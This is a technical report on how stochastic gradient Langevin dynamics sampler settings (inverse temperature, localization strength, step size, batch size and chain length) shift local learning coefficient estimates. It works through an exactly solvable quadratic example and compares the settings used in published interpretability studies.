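# How sampler settings change local learning coefficient estimates

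## What is estimated, and which settings the sampler needs

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined at a point in a neural network's parameter space. It measures how fast the volume of nearby points with nearly as low a loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. Neural networks have many such points because different weights can compute the same function, so their LLC is usually well below what a count of the weights would suggest. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded for models with this kind of redundancy. Researchers can't compute the LLC exactly for an ordinary trained network, so they estimate it with a random sampler, and the estimate depends partly on the sampler's settings.

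Most of the interest in these estimates comes from developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) can fall smoothly while one internal mechanism replaces another, so researchers want a second measure that registers the change. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints (saved copies) of a language model with about 3 million parameters, and used plateaus in the curve to divide training into stages. Most of the stages matched recognisable events, in which the model learned which word fragments follow which, then common longer sequences, and then a circuit for continuing patterns that had already occurred in the text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes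 that researchers have so far matched LLC changes to known events after training was over, and that nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition in advance.

### The LLC as a volume exponent

Take parameters w* at a local minimum of the loss and choose a small tolerance δ. Some region around w* has a loss within δ of the minimum. Call its volume V(δ). As δ shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it follows a power law:

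V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ, up to a power of log(1/δ)

The exponent λ is the LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it in this form, together with the estimator that later studies have adopted. The loss in the definition is the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution rather than over a training set. (Papers tend to write ε for the tolerance and ε again for the sampler's step size. Using δ for the tolerance keeps the two apart.)

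The exponent λ measures how fast the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance δ falls, as three losses with two parameters show. For w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1, and a hundredfold cut in the tolerance cuts the area a hundredfold. The loss w₁² does not depend on w₂, so within the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the region is a strip of area 4√δ. Here λ = 1/2, and the same cut shrinks the area only tenfold. The loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Its area in the same square is 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2). The first term dominates for small δ, so λ = 1/4, and a hundredfold cut in the tolerance leaves almost a third of the area.

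Stretching a bowl does not change the exponent. The loss 2w₁² + w₂² has an elliptical low-loss region with area πδ/√2, which is smaller than the disc's area but still proportional to δ, so λ is still 1. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) presents these four losses alongside the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature. The two bowls have the same LLC but determinants of 4 and 8, while the two degenerate losses have different LLCs but the same determinant, 0. Curvature and degeneracy are separate properties, and describing the LLC as "flatness" can mislead because the word suggests curvature.

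A non-degenerate minimum with d parameters has λ = d/2, or one half for each direction. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, and one along which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes a quarter. Real networks mix these kinds of directions in ways that a simple count can't capture. Calculating λ exactly requires resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that is infeasible for most architectures. The exception is the deep linear network, a stack of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity between them. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its λ in 2024, so researchers can check their estimates for these networks against exact values.

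### The estimator and the sampler

Measuring a volume directly in millions of dimensions is hopeless, but the same exponent governs an average that a computer can approximate. Lau and colleagues begin with a probability distribution over parameters, the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² )

Lₙ(w) is the average loss of parameters w on a dataset of n examples. The inverse temperature β scales how heavily the loss counts. It appears only in the product nβ, so the setting that matters is nβ. The localization strength γ sets how strongly a quadratic term pulls w back to w*. Along a direction in which the loss is flat, the distribution is a bell curve around w* with standard deviation 1/√γ, so w typically moves about 1 from w* in that direction when γ = 1 and about 0.1 when γ = 100.

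The LLC estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*) )

where E stands for the average over the localized posterior. In words: perturb the parameters in the way the posterior prescribes, see how much the loss rises on average, and multiply by nβ.

A short argument shows why this recovers an exponent. If the volume within excess loss u grows as u^λ, then the amount of volume at excess loss u is proportional to u^(λ−1). The posterior weights that volume by exp(−nβu). The product is proportional to a gamma density with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. The argument leaves out the pull towards w*, the logarithmic factor, and the gap between the loss on n examples and the population loss. Watanabe's theory deals with the last two in the limit of large n, at β = 1/log n. For the pull, Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localized version recovers the LLC under suitable conditions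 on γ. Their experiments agree with the conjecture, but they give no proof and do not know the exact conditions. It is therefore best to distinguish λ̂, which depends on the settings of the estimation procedure, from λ, which is a property of the loss.

To draw parameters from the posterior, researchers mostly use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. Each step changes the parameters as follows:

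wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) ( nβ ∇Lₘ(wₜ) + γ (wₜ − w*) ) + √ε · ξₜ

Here wₜ is the current position, ε is the step size, ∇Lₘ is the gradient of the loss on a random mini-batch of m examples, and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every parameter. The first term in the bracket moves the parameters downhill, the second moves them back towards w*, and the noise moves them in random directions. The factors ε/2 and √ε come from Langevin diffusion, a continuous random motion that settles into a chosen distribution if downhill drift and noise are in exactly this ratio. SGLD divides that motion into steps of length ε and replaces the full gradient with a mini-batch estimate, and both approximations introduce error.

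### One estimation run

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a complete set of settings for small transformers, which makes it a good example for following the estimation from checkpoint to final number. The settings are nβ = 30, γ = 0.01, ε = 0.00005, m = 1,024, and 8 chains (independent runs of the sampler) of 4,000 steps each.

The program first loads the checkpoint, whose parameters become w*, and computes the baseline loss Lₙ(w*). Each chain starts at w*. At every step, the program draws 1,024 examples and computes their loss and its gradient. It multiplies the gradient by εnβ/2 = 0.00075, adds the tiny pull towards w*, adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.007 to each parameter, and updates the parameters. It also records the mini-batch loss. Averaging these losses, as Lau and colleagues do, avoids a separate pass over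 the whole dataset at every step.

The recorded loss climbs at first because the chain starts at the bottom of a basin and takes time to spread out. The program discards the first 2,500 steps as burn-in, which leaves 1,500 losses in each of 8 chains, or 12,000 in all. Suppose these losses average 2.50 and the baseline was 0.50 (invented figures). The estimate is then 30 × (2.50 − 0.50) = 60. Repeating the run at every checkpoint gives a curve over training. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each checkpoint so every run uses the same noise and the same sequence of batches, which makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

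The baseline needs care because nβ multiplies any error in it. Lau and colleagues compute it on the full dataset, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland take it from the chain's first mini-batch. At nβ = 30, a baseline error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 0.03. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, and the same error shifts the estimate by 72.

### Settings that define the quantity, and settings that only affect the sampling

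The settings in that run fall into two groups. Those in the first group, the inverse temperature and the localization strength γ, appear in the formula for the posterior, so changing either one changes the distribution and therefore the true value of the average. A perfect sampler with unlimited time would return different numbers at γ = 1 and γ = 100, and both would be correct. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on γ but then drop γ from the notation, which makes the dependence easy to forget. By contrast, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) studies how the inverse temperature affects the estimate.

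Step size, batch size, chain length, number of chains and burn-in do not change the posterior, only how well a finite run approximates it. If the estimate moves when one of them changes, at least one of the two runs was inaccurate. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared two samplers targeting the same distribution on a small network with two hidden layers. One was SGLD with batches of 32, and the other was a slower algorithm that uses the full gradient and rejects bad steps. They gave nearly identical estimates across datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples. Hoogland and colleagues likewise found that batch size made a negligible difference over the range they tried.

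Researchers can use accuracy to choose the settings in the second group, but accuracy alone cannot settle those in the first. For a given posterior and computing budget, there is a best step size. No comparable test can identify the right γ, because each γ defines a slightly different quantity to estimate.

The division is less clear for short chains. In the run above, γ = 0.01 allows the posterior a standard deviation of 10 along a flat direction, but noise of 0.007 per step, accumulated over 4,000 steps, carries a chain only about 0.45. By then the pull towards w* has had little effect, and the chain stays near w* in its flattest directions because the run ends. This does no harm where the loss is exactly flat, since moving further would not change the loss. In gently curved directions, however, the run ends before the chain has moved far enough to capture their full contribution to the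 estimate, so a short run acts like extra localization that γ does not reflect.

### Notation that differs between papers

Anyone who copies settings from one paper into another's code has to check several conventions, sometimes within a single paper.

The update above has step size ε, with ε/2 multiplying the drift and noise of variance ε. A common alternative uses η for the drift and variance 2η for the noise, so that η = ε/2. Lau and colleagues use the first convention in their update. They recommend an acceptance probability as a check on step size, but their formula for it uses the second convention while keeping the letter ε. The value entered in that formula must therefore be half the update's ε.

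Papers are inconsistent about the factor of ½ in the term that pulls the sampler toward w*. Furman and Lau write the posterior with γ‖w − w*‖², but their update matches the version with (γ/2)‖w − w*‖². Hitchcock and Hoogland use γ in the main text and γ/2 in an appendix, and their pseudocode agrees with the appendix. Hoogland and colleagues print the update once with an additional ½ on γ and once without. Where formula and pseudocode disagree, the pseudocode is more likely to match what was run.

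Some authors specify how far the sampler may go from w* instead of the strength γ of the pull toward it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a variance σ², with γ = 1/σ². For a radius h, γ = 1/h², so a radius of 0.1 means γ = 100. Lau and colleagues first use γ for the radius of a ball around w* and later for the strength of the pull, so a large γ means loose confinement at first and tight confinement later.

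A reported value such as 0.07 is probably β, and a value such as 30 is probably nβ. The labels papers use do not help much in telling them apart. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure* calls nβ a "temperature" in one place and an "effective sample size" in another, although a larger nβ means a lower temperature.

The worst misreadings occur when a listed setting already includes the step size. For their regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues list a localization strength of 0.01, but this is the value of εγ/2, with ε = 0.0003. The actual γ is therefore 2 × 0.01 / 0.0003 ≈ 67, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.12. *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, which studies the same kind of model, also lists a localization strength of 0.01, but there it is γ itself. The identical entries thus represent values of γ that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. The inverse temperature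 in the first study must be converted the same way: a listed value of 0.01 for εnβ/2 gives nβ ≈ 67. However, Hoogland and colleagues state elsewhere that they set nβ to m/log m, which would be about 148 for their batch size of m = 1,024, so the published description does not settle which value they used.

In common units, some published settings look like this:

| Study and model | nβ | γ | ε | Steps per chain (discarded) |
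|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.00000002 | 50,000 (45,000) |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | about 22 | 100 in the text, 200 in the table | 0.001 | 200 (none stated) |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | about 67 | about 67 | 0.0003 | 5,000 (1,000) |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4,000 (2,500) |

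The values of nβ vary by a factor of more than 3,000, and those of γ by a factor of at least 10,000. Both settings help define what is measured, so estimates of 60 from two different rows do not indicate the same degree of degeneracy.

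## An example that can be solved exactly: how the three settings move the estimate

When two runs on the same network disagree, their settings may have defined different quantities, or one of the samplers may have been inaccurate. An ordinary network offers little help in telling these cases apart, because nobody knows the right answer for it. A quadratic loss is simple enough to have a formula for every stage of the procedure:

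L(x) = ½ (h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + h₃x₃² + …)

Here x is the displacement from the minimum w*, and each hᵢ is the curvature along one direction (some papers use h for a radius instead). If every curvature is positive, the LLC is half the number of directions, regardless of how large or small the curvatures are.

A loss with three directions, of curvature 100, 1 and 0.01, is enough to show the main effects. Its LLC is 1.5. The numbers in this example were calculated for this report as an illustration and are not published results, but most of the formulas behind them have published counterparts.

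### Perfect sampling and the cutoff curvature

Putting this loss into the localized posterior gives a separate bell curve for each direction, centred on w* with variance 1/aᵢ, where

aᵢ = nβhᵢ + γ

The average loss along a direction is half its curvature times its variance, or hᵢ/(2aᵢ). The baseline loss is zero, so multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives the value that a perfect sampler would return:

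λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) approximates a network's localized posterior with the same kind of bell curve. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives the same average in matrix form, with extra terms for a loss that has a nonzero gradient at w*.

Each direction adds something between 0 and ½. Dividing the top and bottom of its term by nβ shows what decides the amount:

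½ · hᵢ / (hᵢ + γ/(nβ))

The ratio γ/(nβ) is the cutoff curvature. A direction with exactly this curvature adds ¼. One that is ten times steeper adds 0.45, and one that is ten times flatter adds 0.05. For the three-direction example, the terms are as follows:

| nβ | γ | Cutoff curvature | Term for h = 100 | Term for h = 1 | Term for h = 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.033 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.115 | 1.10 |
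| 30 | 100 | 3.3 | 0.484 | 0.115 | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 1.37 |

All three estimates are correct for their settings, and all are below 1.5. Strengthening the pull from 1 to 100 removes the flattest direction from the count and most of the middle one. Raising nβ tenfold brings most of the flattest direction back into the count. With a perfect sampler, the estimate depends only on the ratio of nβ to γ, so nβ = 300 with γ = 10 gives 1.10 again. Their sizes also affect a real sampler, because larger values of aᵢ require smaller steps.

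Statisticians have used a sum of this form for decades. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls it the effective dimension, the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine, and generalises it, following David MacKay's 1992 work. For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is half the effective dimension, and γ acts as the regulariser (the term that keeps parameters near a default value).

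As the cutoff approaches zero, the contributions of all curved directions become equal, and the estimate approaches half the rank of the Hessian. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) reaches a similar result by rescaling the steps and the noise so that the expected loss near a minimum depends on how many directions are curved, but not on how steep they are.

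Directions below the cutoff can together add a lot to the estimate, even though each one alone is negligible. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) notes that training typically leaves a network's Hessian with a few large eigenvalues (curvatures along its main directions) and many near zero. A direction a thousand times flatter than the cutoff adds only about 0.0005, but a million such directions add about 500. Their terms are close to nβhᵢ/(2γ), so doubling γ roughly halves their total. An estimate from a large network could therefore depend heavily on γ even if γ has no visible effect on the steep directions.

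### A finite step inflates the steep directions

For the quadratic loss, one sampler step with the full gradient moves each coordinate according to

x ← (1 − εa/2) x + √ε · ξ

The step first multiplies the variance by (1 − εa/2)² and then adds ε. After many steps the variance settles at the value that this operation leaves unchanged:

variance = (1/a) · 1/(1 − εa/4)

The correct variance is 1/a, so a finite step multiplies the direction's term in the estimate by 1/(1 − εa/4). This multiplier is above 1 and grows without limit as εa approaches 4. When εa exceeds 4, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous displacement, and the chain diverges. Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, give the same variance and limit, using the same ε/2 convention. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) has 2 where this formula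 has 4, because its step size is half of ε.

At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the steepest direction in the example has a = 3,001. A step size of 0.0001 increases its term by about 8%, and a step size of 0.001 quadruples it, from 0.50 to 2.00. The terms for the other two directions barely change because their values of a are only 31 and 1.3.

The fourfold case is the dangerous one because the chain does not diverge. Before the noise is added, each step carries the chain past the minimum to about half its previous distance on the other side. The displacement therefore stays bounded, and the loss trace (the loss plotted against the step number) levels off as it would in a healthy run, but at too high a value. The total estimate is then 2.60, which is impossible for a three-parameter model because an LLC cannot exceed half the parameter count, or 1.5 here. In a network with millions of parameters, this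 limit is usually too far above the estimate to reveal the error.

Staying below the stability limit is therefore a weak requirement. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) sets a stricter limit for its Gaussian example by requiring that a step not carry the chain past the minimum before the noise is added. In our notation this means εa ≤ 2, which still allows the variance to double. Keeping the variance inflation below 10% requires εa below about 0.36, and keeping it below 1% requires εa below about 0.04.

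Since a contains nβ, a step size that works at one inverse temperature can fail at another. Raising nβ from 30 to 300 while leaving ε at 0.0001 inflates the steepest term fourfold, as raising ε tenfold did. For a million examples, β = 1/log n gives nβ of about 72,000, and the stability limit on ε at a curvature of 100 is then near 0.0000006. This fits the remark in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that researchers have moved away from β = 1/log n because the sampler behaves better at other inverse temperatures.

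Cai tests the formula numerically. The loss is u², which has curvature 2, and the sampler uses exact gradients at nβ = 10,000. The localization radius is 2, so γ = 0.25, which is far too weak to matter here. Each run takes 100,000 steps and discards the first 30%, and the baseline is the known minimum loss. Cai's step size is half of ε, so the two step sizes tested correspond to εa = 0.2 and εa = 0.4.

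| εa | Perfect sampler | Finite-step formula | Measured mean (standard deviation over five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5000 | 0.5263 | 0.5275 (0.0061) |
| 0.4 | 0.5000 | 0.5556 | 0.5549 (0.0040) |

The formula's prediction is well within one standard deviation of the measurement both times, while the perfect-sampler value is more than 13 standard deviations away at the larger step. The test covers a single steep direction. It does not measure the effect of the cutoff, because γ is negligible, or of short chains, because 100,000 steps are ample for this loss.

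### Mini-batches add more variance

A mini-batch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random amount, which adds variance at every step on top of the noise that the sampler injects on purpose. Let s² be the variance of the gradient across individual examples, along one direction. If it is the same everywhere near w*, a batch of m examples multiplies the direction's variance by a further

1 + ε(nβ)²s²/(4m)

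Nemeth and Fearnhead derive this correction with a general symbol for the gradient noise, and the version above substitutes the LLC settings. The correction raises the estimate, as the finite step does. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) gives a bound on the variance of SGLD with the same dependence on step size divided by batch size. Consistent with this, the variance in its simulations fell as the batch grew from 2 to 256 examples with the step size fixed.

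The effect of gradient noise depends heavily on nβ. For a probabilistic model that matches its data, s² is about equal to the curvature, a standard result in statistics. Under that assumption, gradient noise raises the variance in the example's steepest direction by only 0.2% at nβ = 30, ε = 0.0001 and m = 1,024. At nβ = 72,000, with the same batch size and a smaller step that keeps εa at 0.3, the variance would be more than six times too large. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has much smaller gradient noise at w*, so this figure is more a warning than a prediction. Nemeth and Fearnhead suggest choosing the batch size so that the injected noise dominates the gradient noise within a single step. Smaller steps make this easier, because halving ε halves the variance of the injected noise but quarters that of the gradient noise.

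### A short chain misses the flat directions

Every chain starts at w* with no spread at all and has to build up its variance. After T steps, a direction has reached approximately the fraction

1 − exp(−εaT)

of its final variance, provided that εa is small. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (2018) gives the exact distribution after any number of steps for a Gaussian target, and this fraction follows from it.

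The variance approaches its final value much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. In the example at nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the direction with curvature 100 reaches 95% of its final variance in about 10 steps, and the one with curvature 1 takes about 1,000. The flattest direction, which has a = 1.3, needs about 23,000 steps and reaches only about 40% of its final variance after 4,000.

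The estimate averages over many draws, so the shortfall also depends on burn-in. Averaging the loss over all 4,000 steps would capture 22% of the flattest direction's term. Discarding the first 2,500 steps as burn-in would raise this to 34%. No choice of burn-in can raise it above the 40% reached at the final step, so exceeding 40% would require a longer chain or a larger step.

A rough rule follows for comparing the length of a run with its localization. Early on, the variance in a flat direction is close to εT, which is what a pull of strength 1/(εT) would allow if the chain ran forever. Adding 1/(εT) to γ in the perfect-sampler formula reproduces the variance at the end of a finite chain to within about 30%. (This rule is a derivation made here, and it ignores mini-batch noise.)

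By this rule, γ has little effect on the cutoff in some published settings. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, γ is 0.01 but 1/(εT) is 5. The cutoff curvature is therefore close to 0.17, about 500 times the value calculated from nβ and γ alone. For the largest deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues, 1/(εT) is about 1,000 while γ is 1. In Hoogland and colleagues' runs on a language model, however, 1/(εT) is 5 and γ is 100 or more, so γ does set the cutoff. Where run length sets the cutoff and curvatures are spread evenly across many scales, changing the number of steps changes the estimate much as changing γ would.

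### The two errors pull in opposite directions

The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest direction then determines how many steps the chain needs. *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* (Chok, 2026) describes the same conflict for Gaussian targets in general, where a single step size must be small enough for the narrowest direction, so the chain moves slowly along the widest. The number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of a, which is about 2,300 in the example at nβ = 30 and γ = 1.

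Stronger localization reduces this ratio. At γ = 100 it is 31, and about 300 steps at ε = 0.0001 bring every direction to 95% of its variance, but the estimate falls to 0.60. The settings that gave 1.37, nβ = 300 and γ = 1, need a step size of 0.00001 to keep the inflation at 8%, and therefore about 75,000 steps. Settings that include more directions in the estimate are also harder to sample, so a run may converge quickly because it has excluded most of the flat directions.

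With the length fixed at 4,000 steps (2,500 discarded) and the posterior fixed at nβ = 30 and γ = 1, changing only the step size gives these averages over many chains:

| Step size ε | Term for h = 100 | Term for h = 1 | Term for h = 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sampler | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.115 | 1.10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.540 | 0.484 | 0.040 | 1.06 |
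| 0.0006 | 0.909 | 0.486 | 0.106 | 1.50 |
| 0.001 | 2.001 | 0.488 | 0.113 | 2.60 |

At the smallest step, the estimate is too low because the chain has not finished exploring. At the largest, it is far too high because the steep direction's term is inflated. In between, the errors partly cancel, so the total of 1.06 at ε = 0.0001 looks better than it is. The flattest direction's term is about two thirds too low there, and the steepest direction's is 8% too high.

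In the row for 0.0006, the estimate of 1.50 equals the LLC, although a perfect sampler with these settings would return 1.10. The two agree only because inflation in one direction happens to equal the amount that localization removed from the others. The same could happen when researchers test estimates against the known LLC of a deep linear network. A match there is much stronger evidence if it persists when the step size changes.

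A single run also scatters randomly around these averages. With 8 chains at ε = 0.0001, the estimate would vary around 1.06 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is larger than the total bias. Most of this scatter comes from the middle direction, where draws stay correlated for hundreds of steps, so 1,500 draws are worth only a few independent ones. Smaller steps make the correlation worse. As *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains, reducing the bias from the step size increases the variance when the computing budget is fixed. In a large network, scatter from many directions partly averages out, so the relative error can be much smaller than in this example. Bias does not average out, because every inflated direction raises the estimate and every unfinished one lowers it.

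### Where the quadratic picture breaks down

This example assumes that the loss near w* is a bowl with fixed curvatures. If a curvature is negative, the bell curve exists only when γ is large enough to outweigh it. Even at a true minimum, a network's curvature can change as the chain moves away, and the stability limit changes with it, so a step size that is stable at w* can be too large further out. A quadratic also has only one basin, so it cannot show a chain leaving the region under study for another basin.

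The larger gap is degeneracy. Every direction in a quadratic loss is either curved or exactly flat, but real minima can also have directions along which the loss rises as a fourth or higher power, and the Hessian is zero along those too. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) shows that the rank of the Hessian is never more than twice the LLC, and checks this on two models whose LLC is known. At one minimum of a reduced-rank regression (a linear model that passes its inputs through a narrow middle layer), the LLC is 7 but the rank is below 14. The rest of the LLC comes from higher-order terms in the loss, which a list of curvatures does not include.

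Directions can also interact. For a loss such as u²v², the curvature along u depends on the current value of v, so the variance of u can't be calculated separately. Cai tries to repeat the finite-step calculation for this loss and finds that the average of u²v² depends on the average of u²v⁴, which is also unknown. This gives no simple inflation factor, so Cai tries a range of step sizes instead.

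A single estimate cannot distinguish a degenerate direction from a quadratic one with low curvature. A contribution of ¼ may come from a quadratic direction whose curvature equals the cutoff, or from a fourth-power direction, whose true exponent is ¼. Given an accurate sampler, raising nβ while holding γ fixed would distinguish them, because the quadratic direction's contribution would climb towards ½ while the fourth-power direction's would settle at ¼.

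## Choosing the inverse temperature and the localization strength

With γ fixed, a larger nβ lowers the cutoff curvature and should bring the estimate closer to the LLC. The value from singular learning theory is about 72,000 for a dataset of a million examples, but several studies of transformers use values below 100. The sampler works better at these smaller values, though the estimate then describes the loss at a coarser scale than the LLC does. The choice of γ also changes that scale.

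### The value that theory supports

In 2013 Sumio Watanabe proved a theorem about posterior averages at the inverse temperature β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is a positive constant. For the LLC estimate it gives

λ̂ = λ + U · √(λβ₀ / (2 log n)) + terms of order 1/log n

U is a random quantity that depends on which n examples are in the dataset. Its average over datasets is zero, so the estimate is unbiased in the limit of large n. If the model can represent the true data distribution exactly, the variance of U is below 1, and the leading term of the estimate's variance is then below λβ₀/(2 log n). This bound is proportional to β₀. With a million examples and an LLC of 100, the corresponding bound on the standard deviation is 1.9 at β₀ = 1 and 3.8 at β₀ = 4.

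This scatter comes from differences between datasets, so even a perfect sampler would not remove it. A larger β₀ makes the posterior depend more on the particular dataset, so the estimate varies more from one dataset to the next.

The theorem assumes that w* is a true minimum of the population loss and that the parameters stay inside a compact (closed and bounded) neighbourhood in which no point has a lower loss. LLC estimation only approximates these conditions. A checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely a minimum, and the localized posterior pulls chains towards w* but has no boundary to stop them from leaving the neighbourhood. The theorem's requirement of large n is also hard to meet because the error terms shrink like 1/log n, so going from a million examples to a trillion only halves them.

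*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* points out that the theorem does not require β₀ = 1. The theorem describes what happens when β₀ stays fixed as n grows, so that nβ grows too. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses nβ = 30, which for a million examples would mean β₀ ≈ 0.0004. At a single dataset size, any nβ corresponds to some β₀. But if nβ stays at 30 for every dataset size, β₀ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the theorem no longer guarantees that more data will bring the estimate closer to the LLC.

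### What a low nβ changes

By the definition of the estimate, the sampled parameters have an average excess loss of λ̂/(nβ). For an estimate of 60, this is about 0.0008 at nβ = 72,000 and 2 at nβ = 30. The LLC is defined in the limit where the excess loss goes to zero. An estimate of 60 at nβ = 30 instead describes the region where the loss is about 2 higher than at the checkpoint, and the loss may have a different shape there.

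The one-parameter loss 0.01w² + w⁴ shows the difference. Very close to the minimum the quadratic term dominates, so the LLC is ½. Further out the fourth-power term takes over, and the volume grows as it would with an exponent of ¼. A perfect sampler without localization would return these values:

| nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 |
| 3,000 | 0.33 |
| 72,000 | 0.44 |
| Limit (the LLC) | 0.50 |

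At nβ = 30 the quadratic term has almost no effect on the estimate, which can reverse the ranking of two models. The loss u⁶ + v⁶ has an LLC of ⅓, and without localization its estimate is ⅓ at every nβ. At nβ = 30 it therefore looks more complex than the first loss (0.33 against 0.26), although its LLC is lower. The error from a low nβ thus differs between models, so comparing them doesn't remove it.

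Researchers accept this because a high nβ requires tiny steps and amplifies both mini-batch noise and any error in the baseline loss. A further reason applies to checkpoints that are not minima. Cai works out the case of a loss with a constant slope g and no curvature at all, for which the LLC estimate is

λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ

The chain moves downhill until the localizing pull stops it, so the sampled loss is lower than the baseline. For a gradient of length 0.01 and γ = 100, the slope adds −0.0009 to the estimate at nβ = 30 and about −5,200 at nβ = 72,000. No real loss would stay linear over the distance the chain travels in the second case, so −5,200 is not a realistic value, but it shows why an nβ that suits a fully trained toy model can be useless halfway through the training of a transformer. Doubling γ halves the effect, while halving nβ reduces it to a quarter.

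### Inverse temperature as a control on resolution

If a language model's checkpoints are not minima of its loss, it is surprising that the estimates behave sensibly. Hoogland and colleagues suggested that the sampler might effectively be exploring a different loss that has a critical point at the checkpoint. *Modes of Sequence Models* formalizes this suggestion and examines which patterns in the data can affect the estimate.

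The paper starts with a table of how likely each continuation is after each context. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits this table into simple patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. One mode that the paper found in a large text corpus links contexts such as an opening bracket and a Roman numeral to a closing bracket. For a simple kind of word pair, the mode's strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with probability one in 10,000 has strength 0.01 and one with probability one in a million has strength 0.001. Removing all modes below some cutoff strength gives a simplified data distribution and therefore a simplified loss.

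The main theorem compares two chains that start from the same point and receive the same random noise. One chain uses the gradients of the real loss, and the other uses those of the simplified loss. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms that can be made as small as desired, the two LLC estimates differ by less than

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

A bounds how much the two gradients differ, and B bounds how much the two losses differ. Q is the steepest slope of the loss in the region the chains visit. M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, so no curvature in the region exceeds M. The estimate hardly changes if the missing patterns have little effect on the loss and its gradient near the checkpoint.

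The first term comes from tracking the distance between the chains. At each step, the difference in gradients increases the distance by up to εnβA/2, and in the worst case the curvature increases it by another εnβM/2 times its current size. The localization pull reduces it by εγ/2 times its current size. If γ is larger than nβM, the pull is stronger than the curvature's effect, and the distance cannot grow beyond A/(γ/(nβ) − M). Multiplying this limit by the slope Q and by nβ gives the largest effect the distance can have on the estimate. The second term covers the direct effect of using a different loss, once for the sampled average and once for the baseline.

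So the theorem requires γ > nβM, and few published settings come near this. The condition amounts to saying that M must be smaller than the cutoff curvature γ/(nβ):

| Settings | nβ | γ | M must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modes of Sequence Models*, for the language model Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | about 22 | 100 or 200 | about 4.5 or 9 |
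| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | about 67 | about 67 | 1 |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | about 72,000 | 1 | 0.00001 |

For comparison, *Modes of Sequence Models* cites a measured maximum curvature of 150 for a small trained image classifier with 270,000 parameters. Its authors found no such measurements for large transformers, so they could not say whether even their own settings meet the condition. They suggest that halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is still below the classifier's curvature but of the same order of magnitude.

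The theorem guarantees insensitivity to fine patterns only when every curvature is below the cutoff, meaning that the localization pull is stronger than the loss in every direction. Each direction then contributes less than ¼ instead of its full ½, so for a quadratic loss the estimate is less than half the LLC.

A study that fails the condition may still produce estimates that are insensitive to weak modes. The proof treats all curvature as if it drove the two chains apart, but upward curvature brings them together. Only downward curvature requires strong localization, so a sharper proof might cover far more of the settings in the table.

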